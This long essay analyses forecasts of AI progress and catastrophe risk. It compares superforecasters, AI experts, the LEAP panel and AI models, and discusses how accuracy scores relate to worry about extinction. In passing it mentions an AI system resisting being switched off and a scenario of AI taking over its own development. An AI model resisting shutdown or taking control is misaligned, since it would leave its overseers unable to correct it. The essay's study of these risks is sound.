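Some low forecasts may reflect the prize rules more than doubts about AI. At least two years must pass between a solution's publication and the award, and many doubters thought this made 2027 nearly impossible. If they took the question to require an award, they could have forecast 3% and still expected a proof in 2026. Their written reasons suggest that many also doubted AI could do the mathematics.

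This was probably the largest surprise of the period, and it didn't favour the experts. Superforecasters also aren't always more cautious than the experts. In the same round of questions, they expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 45% of sales of recently approved American drugs by 2040, while the experts expected 25%.

### Which groups were too slow

Todd compared forecasts from several groups with the 18 months of progress up to October 2026. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most and that AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. When they promised something within six months, a forecast of six to 18 months would have done well.

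Todd joined LEAP in August 2025, so he could also score his own forecasts. The table includes them where he had already been more optimistic than most of the panel.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, on hard programming problems | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
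| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The length of a software task here means how long it would take a skilled person. METR, formerly ARC Evals, keeps this measure.

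The FrontierMath row shows how much the choice of forecasters matters. The AI Digest respondents predicted 40% for the end of 2025, which was almost exactly right. Most LEAP panellists gave forecasts below Todd's 32%, even though they answered months later, with more information and an extra year before the deadline.

Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. AI had begun improving faster in 2024, and he wasn't sure that this would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. On a steady exponential curve, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings, so someone who sees a two-point gain and expects another will forecast far too low. He would have done better by extending the faster trend, and a trend rule also did about as well as the XPT's participants.

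Like the Olympiad question, most of these results came in early. Four of the five rows concern forecasts for the end of 2026 that AI had already beaten by October. A forecast for the same date that was too high couldn't yet count as a failure. Todd's own median for the revenue of leading AI companies, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may prove too high. But the order in which questions resolve can't easily explain a miss as large as a score of 94% when forecasters expected about 30%.

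Even *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of how AI might rapidly take over its own development, was roughly right, though many readers considered it extreme. It assumed that the largest AI company would have annualised revenue of $38 billion by September 2026, and Anthropic had around $65 billion. Todd cites an estimate by the *AI 2027* team that events overall have moved 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario described, which makes it slightly too fast but closer than most forecasts.

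Most forecasters underestimated what AI could do and how much customers would pay for it, but they were right that it wouldn't yet have large effects on GDP or employment. The XPT's sceptics had relied heavily on the idea that societies adapt slowly, and the economic data so far are consistent with that idea.

### AI catches up with superforecasters

AI systems also got better at forecasting. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test that automatically generates questions about future events, so a system can't score well by remembering the answers.

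When the test began in 2024, superforecasters ranked first and the median member of the public ranked second. By October 2025, the public had fallen to 22nd, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses. The systems that overtook the public still trailed the superforecasters.

By July 2026, several AI models had probably caught up with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* ranks a system from Cassi AI highest, followed by entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and discards what is irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning before giving the final probability.

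ForecastBench has two kinds of questions. One kind comes from regularly updated data, such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. AI had matched superforecasters on these by May 2026, which isn't surprising, since a computer can look up thousands of past cases. The other comes from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and often concerns events with few precedents. In July, Cassi's system became the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on this second kind.

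"Parity" here means the data can't show a difference. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. For the xAI and Google DeepMind entries, the figure is between 14% and 16%, so those systems could well be somewhat less accurate than the superforecasters.

The comparison also relies on superforecasters' answers from 2024, when FRI last collected them for ForecastBench, so FRI has to estimate how superforecasters would have done on the newer questions. That estimate becomes less reliable with time, and FRI planned to collect new answers from them in the autumn of 2026. *AI forecasting in 2026* also reports that professional forecasters were still ahead of AI systems on Metaculus.

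In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes a smaller comparison he tried on a question about 2040. One AI system gave 7%, another gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave between 5% and 10%, depending on how she read the wording. The first system took five minutes and cost him $8. The agreement suggests that the systems reason much as superforecasters do, but they may also have picked up the superforecasters' mistakes.

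## Whether accuracy on near questions shows whom to trust about 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute hoped the resolved questions would help show whom to believe about 2100, but it found no tendency for the participants who forecast the near future best to give either low or high estimates of AI risk. Such a tendency would have given readers a reason to lean the same way.

This result supports the view that forecasting skill, as measured so far, can't settle the disagreement for either side. People get good at forecasting by finding out when they were wrong, as weather forecasters do every day. Nobody has had that kind of feedback on human extinction, so nobody knows whether the superforecasters' skill carries over. The experts know how neural networks learn, but their ability to predict what societies will do with them is also untested. In their 2025 article, Karger and colleagues "acknowledge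 limits on what even skilled forecasters can achieve" when events are rare or unprecedented.

This argument weakens the superforecasters' case more than the experts'. People trust superforecasters mainly because of their record. If that record has no bearing on 2100, only the sceptics' arguments about AI support the 0.38%. Few of the experts had a record, so their 3% already depended on arguments.

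### Accuracy and worry

FRI scored each participant's short-run accuracy and correlated the scores with participants' forecasts of various long-term risks. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. FRI also sorted participants into quarters by accuracy and compared each quarter's median risk forecasts for 2100. The medians did not consistently rise or fall as accuracy increased.

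The comparison by quarters is easy to understand but can detect only large differences. With 169 participants, each quarter has about 42 people. The middle 90% of answers on AI extinction ranged from one in a million to 37%. If the answers follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, that range implies that each quarter's median is uncertain by a factor of about four in either direction. The medians of two quarters would have to differ about eightfold, as much as those of the superforecasters and the AI experts, before chance became an unlikely explanation.

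*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about digital minds (computers that have experiences of their own), found a similar result. It tested about 50 correlations between participants' beliefs and their accuracy at predicting what others in their own field would say. Four were significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce two or three, and none survived a correction for running so many tests. But the survey measured skill at predicting other people's answers rather than events. In the XPT, the people who were best at predicting others did give lower estimates of AI risk.

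### What luck can hide

Accuracy scores depend partly on luck. A forecaster who gave 90% to something that happened scores better than one who gave it 60%, even if 60% was the better judgement. Over a few dozen questions, some of this luck remains in the scores and makes any link between skill and beliefs look weaker than it is.

Psychologists describe the problem using a score's reliability, the share of its variation that comes from lasting differences between people. A reliability of 1 means that luck plays no part, and 0 means that the score is all luck. If the risk forecasts themselves contain no noise, then

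observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Suppose, for illustration, that the true correlation between skill and worry about AI is 0.3 and the reliability of the accuracy scores is 0.25. FRI should then expect to observe a correlation of 0.3 × √0.25, or 0.15. With 169 people, 0.15 is about the smallest correlation that would be statistically significant, so FRI would have missed the true correlation about half the time.

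A true correlation of 0.3 would matter. Using the same rough bell curve, someone whose skill is one standard deviation above average would typically give a probability of AI extinction about three times the average forecaster's, or about a third of it. At two standard deviations, the difference would be about tenfold.

How much the null result shows therefore depends on how reliable FRI's scores were. The next table keeps the true correlation at 0.3 and changes only the reliability.

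| Reliability of accuracy scores | Expected correlation | Chance that 169 people reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.15 | about 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | about 80% |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | about 90% |

Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, tested how consistent people's forecasting accuracy is. They asked 1,147 people recruited online to forecast quantities such as the dollar-rouble exchange rate, then compared each person's accuracy in the first and last surveys. When people divided 100% among ranges of possible values, the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.26. When they instead gave the values they thought the answer had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of falling below, the correlation was 0.58.

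The reliability of 0.26 would be too low for the XPT if every participant had answered all 38 resolved questions. Zhu and colleagues used sets of only six questions, and luck matters less in longer sets. A standard formula for lengthening a test raises the reliability from 0.26 for six questions to 0.69 for 38. At that reliability, FRI would probably have detected a true correlation of 0.3, and the null result would be fairly strong evidence that skill and worry aren't closely linked.

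The XPT's scores may have been less reliable than that. FRI asked participants to concentrate on as few as 15 of the tournament's 59 questions, so many may have answered only some of those that have resolved. Participants were also more alike in skill than a sample of the public, so luck explains a larger share of the differences between their scores. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a post by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, estimates that it takes around 100 questions to tell skilled forecasters from lucky ones.

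Another problem is that many of the 38 questions had unsurprising answers. In a simulation, Zhu and colleagues found that such questions narrow the gap in scores between good and bad forecasters, because both do well. Very surprising answers can be just as misleading, since the only perfect scores may go to poor forecasters who happened to put extreme probabilities on the right outcome.

Noise in the risk forecasts would weaken the correlation further. The worried group in FRI's 2023 study gave very different answers to one conditional question after an hour of thought than after ten minutes. If a person's estimate of AI risk depends that much on how long they think about it, no measure of skill can predict it very well.

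The scores also covered five subjects, only one of which was AI, and FRI's summary highlights just four AI results. A participant could do well by knowing why green hydrogen would stay expensive, which is little help in judging whether an AI system would resist being switched off.

I think the null result is good evidence against a strong link between general forecasting skill and worry about AI, but only weak evidence against a moderate one. It provides even less evidence about which AI experts to believe, because among 30 people a correlation has to reach about 0.36 to be statistically significant, and even a strong link could go undetected because of noise.

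### Whether the AI misses favour the experts

Someone who wants to know about AI might ignore carbon capture and look only at the AI questions, where the experts did better. The argument for this is that the superforecasters' mistakes on AI may have the same source as their low estimates of the danger. If they underestimated progress on the benchmarks and think extinction unlikely because they assume that the world changes slowly, then the benchmark results are evidence against both forecasts.

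A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one forecaster over another. It is the probability that the first gave to what happened, divided by the probability that the second gave. The experts gave 8.6% to AI winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 and the superforecasters gave 2.3%, so the ratio is about 3.7. For the benchmark results, the ratios are about 2.3 for MATH, 3.5 for MMLU and 2.2 for QuALITY. If the four results were independent, the ratios would multiply:

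3.7 × 2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 ≈ 65

Someone who began by thinking the two groups equally trustworthy would now favour the experts by 65 to 1, a probability of about 98%. Weighting the groups' medians by those odds would put the chance of extinction from AI at 2.96%, just below the experts' median of 3%.

The 98% probability that the experts are the better guides overstates the evidence, mostly because the four results aren't independent. Better language models raise scores on all three benchmarks, and some of the same advances helped AI solve Olympiad problems. If one surprise explains all four results, together they count for about as much as a single question, between 2.2 and 3.7 to 1 in the experts' favor. At the middle of that range, about 2.8 to 1, the probability falls to 74%. The Olympiad result should perhaps count for less than the others anyway, since FRI could score it in 2025 only because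 AI had already won.

The experts also did badly. A forecaster who gave 50% to each of the four results would beat them by about 31 to 1 under the same multiplication. If the misses are a reason to trust the experts over the superforecasters, they are also a reason to trust people who expected even faster progress over the experts. But those people disagree about the danger. An enthusiast who expects AI to cure diseases and a researcher who expects it to kill everyone could have made the same forecasts about MATH.

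The third difficulty is that the four questions tested beliefs about how fast AI would improve, and the two groups disagree more about what happens once it has improved. In the closing survey, the superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070 and extinction a 1% chance if it did, which multiply to 0.13%. With the experts' 20% for AGI's arrival, the result rises only to 0.20%, while the experts' own answers multiply to 1.2%. So a reader can accept the experts' 20% and still end up much closer to the superforecasters on the risk of extinction, unless the misses on the AI questions are also a reason to doubt the 1%.

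A person who was wrong about how quickly AI would improve may also be wrong about how much a very capable AI could do. But this is a guess about why the superforecasters were wrong about AI progress. Their forecasts for carbon capture were far too high, so they don't seem to have held a general belief that nothing changes.

A better test would compare accuracy on AI questions alone with beliefs about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* comes close to this with a survey of 421 people. It divided respondents into those who expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030 and those who expected this later, then compared their scores on five benchmarks. The group that expected it later scored slightly higher on average, 0.059 against −0.014, on a scale where individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. Chance would produce a difference that large about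 39% of the time.

That was a test of timelines rather than worry, and with only five benchmarks over one year, luck could have had a large effect on the result. Most respondents were also worried about AI, so the survey had few sceptics like those in the XPT.

People can agree about benchmarks and disagree about nearly everything else. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. A major difference between them is how much they think a high benchmark score means, and scoring their benchmark forecasts more precisely wouldn't resolve it.

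### A century without a disaster

It may seem that the sceptics gain a little credibility every year that AI doesn't kill everyone. They do, but the amount is tiny.

Suppose someone thinks the true chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is equally likely to be the superforecasters' 0.38% or the experts' 3%. The chance of avoiding extinction from AI is then 99.62% if the superforecasters are right and 97% if the experts are. The ratio of these two chances, called the likelihood ratio, is 1.027, so even if humanity reaches 2100, the probability that the superforecasters were right rises only from 50% to 50.7%.

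Nearer dates reveal even less. The table uses each group's median forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and always starts from an even chance.

| If the event hasn't happened by | Probability that the superforecasters were right, judging by AI extinction | Judging by AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 50.0% | 50.1% |
| 2050 | 50.3% | 51.1% |
| 2100 | 50.7% | 52.7% |

Both groups said that extinction probably won't happen, so survival to 2100 would be only weak evidence for one group's figure over the other's, however skilled the forecasters are. An observer would have to see about 112 separate worlds like this one all survive the century before the evidence favoured the superforecasters' extinction figure over the experts' by 20 to 1.

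An AI catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity would be much stronger evidence than accuracy on near questions. Experts gave a 5% chance of one by 2050 and superforecasters gave 0.73%, so if it happened, it would favour the experts by almost seven to one. But this evidence would come too late to help prevent the catastrophe.

When a disaster doesn't happen, scoring rules slightly favor whoever gave it the lowest probability. A forecaster who writes "one in a trillion" for every disaster gets a better score each year than a careful one who writes 0.1%, until the first disaster happens. Several of the 38 resolved XPT questions concerned unlikely events that didn't occur, so a habit of giving low probabilities probably helped people's accuracy scores. If anything, that should have made optimists about AI look more accurate, but FRI found no correlation.

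Tetlock became famous for making experts attach numbers and dates to vague predictions, then waiting to see who was right. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, points out that waiting is an unsatisfactory way to test a prediction that everyone will die. He describes a newer project involving Tetlock, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast AI disasters of many sizes, starting with the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds. Harford thinks we might learn something about the larger disasters from the smaller ones, which people can at least observe.

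If the two groups disagree sharply on a near-term question, either answer would be far more informative than another decade in which humanity survives. Suppose, to invent an example, that the sceptics give a 5% chance that AI will kill a thousand people in a single accident by 2030 and the worried group gives 40%. If no such accident happens, the result favours the sceptics by 95 to 60, or about 1.6 to 1. If one does, it favours the worried group by 8 to 1.

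Forecasts of small accidents could help show which side to trust about 2100 only if the two sides disagreed about those accidents, and they might not. They would also have to agree on how a small accident should change estimates of the risk of a large one. Some people think an early disaster would frighten governments into acting and so make extinction less likely. Nuclear power has had deadly accidents, but they are weak evidence about the chance of nuclear war.

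FRI has proposed testing whether forecasters can handle very small probabilities. Morris explains that people often treat an unlikely event as impossible until someone asks them to think about it, and then give it too much weight. FRI planned to check whether top forecasters contradict themselves when comparing tiny risks, and to have them forecast events in simulated worlds where the researchers know the true probabilities.

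Tests in simulated worlds could identify people who can tell a 0.001% chance from a 0.1% chance. They could also discredit some forecasts before 2100, just as it's already reasonable to ignore someone who thinks extinction is more likely by 2030 than by 2050. They couldn't show who is right about AI, because whoever builds a simulated world has to decide how it works, and the two sides disagree about how the real world works.

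### What the 2030 questions could add

The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the experts at 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, more than any of the four AI results so far; otherwise it will favour the superforecasters by 99 to 91, or about 1.09 to 1.

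So a "no" would be little evidence about whom to trust. A "yes" would need careful interpretation, partly because the experts' 9% is the median of only five people. The question also depends on what Bostrom is willing to say in public, so a forecaster could be right about what AI systems can do in 2030 but wrong about whether he will call them AGI.

The question about the first publicly known "advanced AI" depends less on one person's choice of words. If a system meets the conditions in 2030, including passing the two-hour Turing test, the date will fall outside the superforecasters' 90% range, which began in 2035, but inside the experts', which began in 2029. But like the benchmark questions, it is about capabilities.

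Some of the other questions bear more directly on how societies respond to AI. FRI asked about the share of people in rich countries who have or want a job, American spending on computer research, and how much of the US economy comes from software and information services. The sceptics expected societies to adopt AI slowly. If AI has become extremely capable by 2030 and these figures have barely moved, that would be evidence for their view that no benchmark could provide. It still wouldn't show that people would stay in control of a system more capable than themselves.

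The accuracy scores will also become more reliable as more questions resolve. If their reliability is 0.25, doubling the number of equally informative questions would raise it to 0.4. With a true correlation of 0.3, FRI would then expect to observe a correlation of 0.19, and its chance of detecting the correlation would rise from about 50% to 70%.

FRI will also be able to check whether the people who were accurate about 2024 were accurate about 2030. If their advantage disappears within eight years, trusting them about a date 78 years away would be hard to justify. If it lasts, that would be the first direct evidence from the XPT that their skill extends beyond a few years. FRI can then check whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead are more or less worried about 2100.

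Adding questions helps show whom to trust only if the two groups expect different answers. Both groups predicted about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each by 2030, so their medians will be about equally accurate whatever the true number is.

FRI found that many of its short-run questions had this problem. According to Morris, experts and superforecasters often agreed about the near future while disagreeing strongly about the existential risks the questions were supposed to help predict. If both sides give an event a 40% chance, the likelihood ratio is 1 whether or not it happens, so the outcome can't show which side is right about 2100. Scoring the question can still show that one individual is more careful than another. FRI concluded that at least some of its questions had failed as early warnings and that future tournaments should reward people for writing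 good questions as well as answering them accurately.

It also planned to ask participants to revise their long-term forecasts after seeing the short-term results. For example, a superforecaster who learned that AI had scored higher on MMLU than she predicted could raise her estimate of extinction risk or keep it the same. If most kept theirs the same, that would suggest their low estimates never depended much on expecting slow progress. Critics could equally conclude that the superforecasters were refusing to learn from their mistakes, and the revised forecasts alone wouldn't show which explanation was right.

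## What later panels and AI forecasters estimate

The XPT's median for AI experts came from about 30 people, and the tournament closed a month before ChatGPT came out. In 2026, FRI asked a much larger panel of experts and four AI models nearly the same question about an AI catastrophe. The new panel's median was a 5% chance by 2100, between the XPT superforecasters' 2.13% and the XPT AI experts' 12%. The AI models' median was 12.3%.

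### A panel chosen in a different way

FRI built LEAP around the people policymakers would be most likely to consult about AI. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the panel's 339 experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. FRI looked for computer scientists among the most-cited researchers in the field and people who had written top-rated conference papers. It looked for industry staff among people credited on leading models and employees of well-funded companies. Panellists could also recommend colleagues, which led to 172 more invitations.

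LEAP asks much less of its participants than the XPT, whose experts signed up for months of debate. Each survey has five or six questions, and FRI pays experts $2,000 a year and superforecasters $1,000, plus prizes for accuracy. In the first three surveys, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each and the median superforecaster spent 90. The short surveys make it easier for busy people to take part, but an expert working at that pace would estimate the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity in about eight minutes.

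About 4,000 people were on FRI's lists, and 280 of them completed a survey. Employees of the top AI companies were less likely than others to take part, and people with ties to effective altruism were more likely. People with those ties made up 14% of those FRI first planned to invite but 28% of those who answered. FRI corrects for this by giving their answers less weight, which lowers their share to 12%.

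LEAP's 12% share is far below the XPT's 42%, even though FRI used a looser definition for LEAP. The XPT figure covers experts who had been to a meetup, while LEAP's covers anyone who works on AI safety or existential risk, or whose employer has had funding ties to the movement. The difference in shares could have a large effect on the median. If everyone with such ties were more worried than everyone without them, the median expert would be more worried than 57% of the unaffiliated experts in LEAP, compared with about 86% in the XPT.

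FRI found that the weighting made no meaningful difference to LEAP's early results. But those results were about AI's progress and uses, and people who agree about progress can still disagree about risk. In Field's survey, safety researchers were much more worried about catastrophes than academics and people in industry were, so the weighting may matter more for questions about risk.

### The 2026 risk estimates

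Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, FRI asked the panel to estimate the chance of a catastrophe directly caused by AI. As in the XPT, a catastrophe meant the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the LEAP experts' overall medians in the table, and its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives their medians for slow and rapid progress.

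| Chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, assuming slow AI progress to 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, assuming rapid AI progress to 2030 | 1% | 5% | 10% |

FRI's post on the survey gives only the experts' medians for this question, so it doesn't show whether superforecasters remain less worried than experts.

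The LEAP experts' estimates of 2% for 2050 and 5% for 2100 are almost exactly the geometric means of the two XPT groups' 2022 medians (1.9% and 5.1%). This is probably a coincidence, and agreement between panels doesn't show that either is right.

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. For 2050 and 2100, the LEAP experts' answers were close to those of the XPT's superforecasters when assuming slow progress, and close to those of its AI experts when assuming rapid progress. Perhaps the two XPT groups in 2022 were imagining different speeds of progress.

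When FRI asked both groups in the XPT to assume AGI by 2070, the ratio between their extinction forecasts fell only from about 9 to 6. This suggests that the speed of AI progress wasn't the main reason they disagreed. But AGI by 2070 is a much milder assumption than AI that surpasses the best humans at nearly everything by 2030, so speed may explain more of the 2022 disagreement than these forecasts suggested.

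The LEAP panellists' written reasons also resemble the arguments from 2022. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill as much as 10% of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

### Superforecasters and smaller disasters

FRI published superforecasters' answers about a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters and experts both thought that if such an event happens, there is an even chance it will happen by 2035. Panellists most often named cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure as the causes.

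Superforecasters clearly don't think AI is harmless. But we can't infer from their answer how likely they would consider a catastrophe, because in the XPT the two groups also agreed about much of the near future and still disagreed strongly about 2100.

Because the two groups gave similar answers, the event will also do little to show which group to trust. The result will favour the superforecasters by 70 to 62 if it happens and the experts by 38 to 30 if it doesn't, and both ratios are close to even.

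### Change of mind or change of panel

The LEAP experts estimated 5%, less than half the 12% estimated by the XPT's AI experts. Either experts became less worried between 2022 and 2026, or FRI surveyed a less worried group. A direct test would compare the same people's answers to the catastrophe question in both years, but FRI hasn't reported one.

FRI did ask LEAP participants a related question twice, in the first survey in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026. It asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers of the people who took both surveys, who include 264 experts and superforecasters.

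| Average expected level by 2040 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

Participants did change their minds, but most changes were small, and about three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer. The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17 because the superforecasters moved further. They may have done so because, as Todd found, they had underestimated recent AI progress the most.

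Over those nine months, the panel came to expect more from AI, and its members thought faster progress would make a catastrophe more likely. It would therefore be odd if the same news had made experts much less worried. This can't be ruled out, though, because people can expect AI to be important without expecting it to be deadly, and some people in FRI's 2023 study became less worried after governments started paying attention to AI.

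The LEAP experts' forecast for catastrophes of every kind suggests that the change of panel matters more than any decline in experts' worry about AI. They gave a 10% chance by 2100, half the XPT experts' 20% and close to the XPT superforecasters' 9.05%. If experts had become less worried only about AI, their forecast for all causes should have fallen by a clearly smaller proportion than their forecast for AI. But the two fell by similar proportions, half for all causes and a little more than half for AI. The simplest explanation is that LEAP's experts are less inclined to expect disasters in general. The comparison is rough, because the XPT's 20% came from experts in several fields.

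### Similar dates for AGI

In the same April and May survey, FRI asked when AGI would arrive. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

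The median expert thought there was an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If they did, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

Those years leave out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Multiplying by 80% to account for this gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 for the experts and by 2047 for the superforecasters. The experts' chance doesn't pass 50% until the late 2050s.

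Even so, the superforecasters' forecast is very different from the XPT's closing survey, in which superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070. Part of the difference comes from the definition, since LEAP's AGI doesn't have to do physical work. The two sets of superforecasters may also include different people. But neither explains why superforecasters now expect AGI slightly earlier than experts do. Superforecasters' median date for AI to complete software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, with an 80% success rate, was also earlier, at 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. In LEAP's 2025 surveys, by contrast, superforecasters expected less progress than experts in 86% of the cases where the two groups differed, according to *Introducing LEAP*.

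Superforecasters can therefore no longer justify a lower risk estimate by saying that AGI is further away than the experts think. If their estimate is still much lower, it must be because they expect AGI to do something different or think it is harder to kill a tenth of humanity. If their estimate has risen to match the experts', timelines may have mattered more than the XPT's conditional forecasts indicated. The superforecasters' median estimate for catastrophe, which is missing, would help show which of these is the case.

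The only evidence so far is indirect, and it suggests that a difference in outlook remains. About 70% of LEAP's superforecasters expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts. In FRI's 2023 study, the sceptics and the worried participants agreed that very capable AI was likely by 2100 but disagreed greatly about the danger.

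### A question that FRI reported wrongly

LEAP's first survey included the slow and rapid scenarios for 2030, along with a moderate one. FRI asked panellists what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for rapid and 28% for slow, and FRI announced these figures as the chances that experts gave to each scenario.

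A commenter under *Introducing LEAP* objected that the share of the panel expected to call progress rapid is not a probability. One panellist might be certain that progress will fall between moderate and rapid, and expect 40% of the panel to call it rapid. Another might see a 50% chance of spectacular progress, which 80% of the panel would call rapid, and a 50% chance of almost no progress, which nobody would call rapid. The second panellist's average is also 40%, so the two give the same answer despite having very different beliefs about AI.

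The commenter also pointed out that the best-matching scenario may still match poorly, so choosing "rapid" doesn't mean that everything in its description has come true. FRI accepted both criticisms and corrected the paper and the announcement, which now describe the 23% as a forecast of how the panel will vote. Readers can't tell from the correction how many panellists gave a probability after misreading the question.

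The catastrophe forecasts don't have this problem, because FRI asked for the chance of a catastrophe and told panellists which scenario to assume. The AGI question partly does. FRI did ask for a proper probability, the chance that a majority would agree, but the answer depends on beliefs about the panel as well as about AI. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 and thinks her colleagues will take five years to recognise it should answer 2045.

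### Four AI models as forecasters

In September 2026, FRI launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), the AI forecasting project that Harford described. FRI selects the four highest-scoring eligible models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability that combines many benchmarks, with no more than one from each model family. The first four were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic.

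The procedure, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes it, runs every week:

1. Each model chooses its own web searches and reads what it finds.
2. It submits its probabilities with a short explanation and a list of its main sources.
3. FRI takes the median of the four models' answers, giving each model the same weight.

On 10 September, the median estimated chance of a catastrophe with AI as the proximate cause was 0.01% within a year, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The next table compares the 2100 figure with the human forecasts.

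| Catastrophe by 2100 | AIRO models | LEAP experts | XPT experts | XPT superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI | 12.3% | 5% | 12% | 2.13% |
| From any cause | 19% | 10% | 20% | 9.05% |

The models' forecasts were very close to those of the XPT's experts on both questions. They placed nearly half of the century's AI risk before 2050, compared with about a third for the XPT's superforecasters.

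The four models' median forecast for 2050 was 6%. Opus 5 gave the lowest forecast, 1.5%, and GPT-6 Astra gave the highest, 7.5%. The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so the other two forecasts average 6%. Neither can exceed 7.5%, so both are at least 4.5%. Opus 5 was therefore well below the other three models, but even if it had answered one in a million, the median would still have been 6%.

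### Whether the models are independent evidence

Skill at ordinary forecasting questions evidently doesn't lead every forecaster to a low estimate of AI risk. The best AI systems now score about as well as superforecasters on ForecastBench, yet AIRO's median for 2100 is almost six times the XPT superforecasters' 2.13%. This seems to weaken one argument for trusting the superforecasters, which was that people with proven forecasting skill had looked at AI and found the risk small.

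The comparison is not entirely fair, because the XPT's superforecasters made their forecasts in 2022 and the models had four more years of news, most of it about AI improving faster than expected. It would be fairer to compare the models with superforecasters in 2026. AIRO's models are also not the ones that reached parity. FRI chose its four models for their general ability rather than their forecasting records, whereas the top entry on ForecastBench was a system built for forecasting. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind such systems.

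The models were also trained on text that people wrote, including decades of argument about AI risk, and they search the web before they answer. Toby Ord's book, the expert surveys and the XPT's results are easy to find. If a model finds the AI experts' estimate of 12% and repeats it, its answer adds nothing to theirs. Blocking its web access wouldn't solve the problem, because the same estimates are probably in its training data.

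Simple copying can't fully explain the models' forecasts, since the models could also have found much lower estimates and had to weight each one. Their weighting may contain some information, as a careful reader's would. But four models from two companies, trained on much the same text, are likely to share mistakes, and taking the median doesn't remove a mistake that all four make.

Forecasters of broadly similar ability can give very different forecasts, and this is true of AI models as well as people. GPT-6 Astra's forecast for 2050 is five times that of Opus 5. In the XPT, the AI experts' median for the same date was about seven times the superforecasters'.

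### What AI forecasters haven't been tested on

ForecastBench's questions resolve fairly soon. Alexander spoke to people at FRI about how well AI systems do on other kinds of questions, and three of the gaps he describes affect forecasts of AI risk.

The first is conditional forecasts. About a year before he wrote, FRI found that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, apparently because they didn't fully understand the questions. The experts he spoke to thought the systems had improved but were still behind top superforecasters. FRI is preparing a better test.

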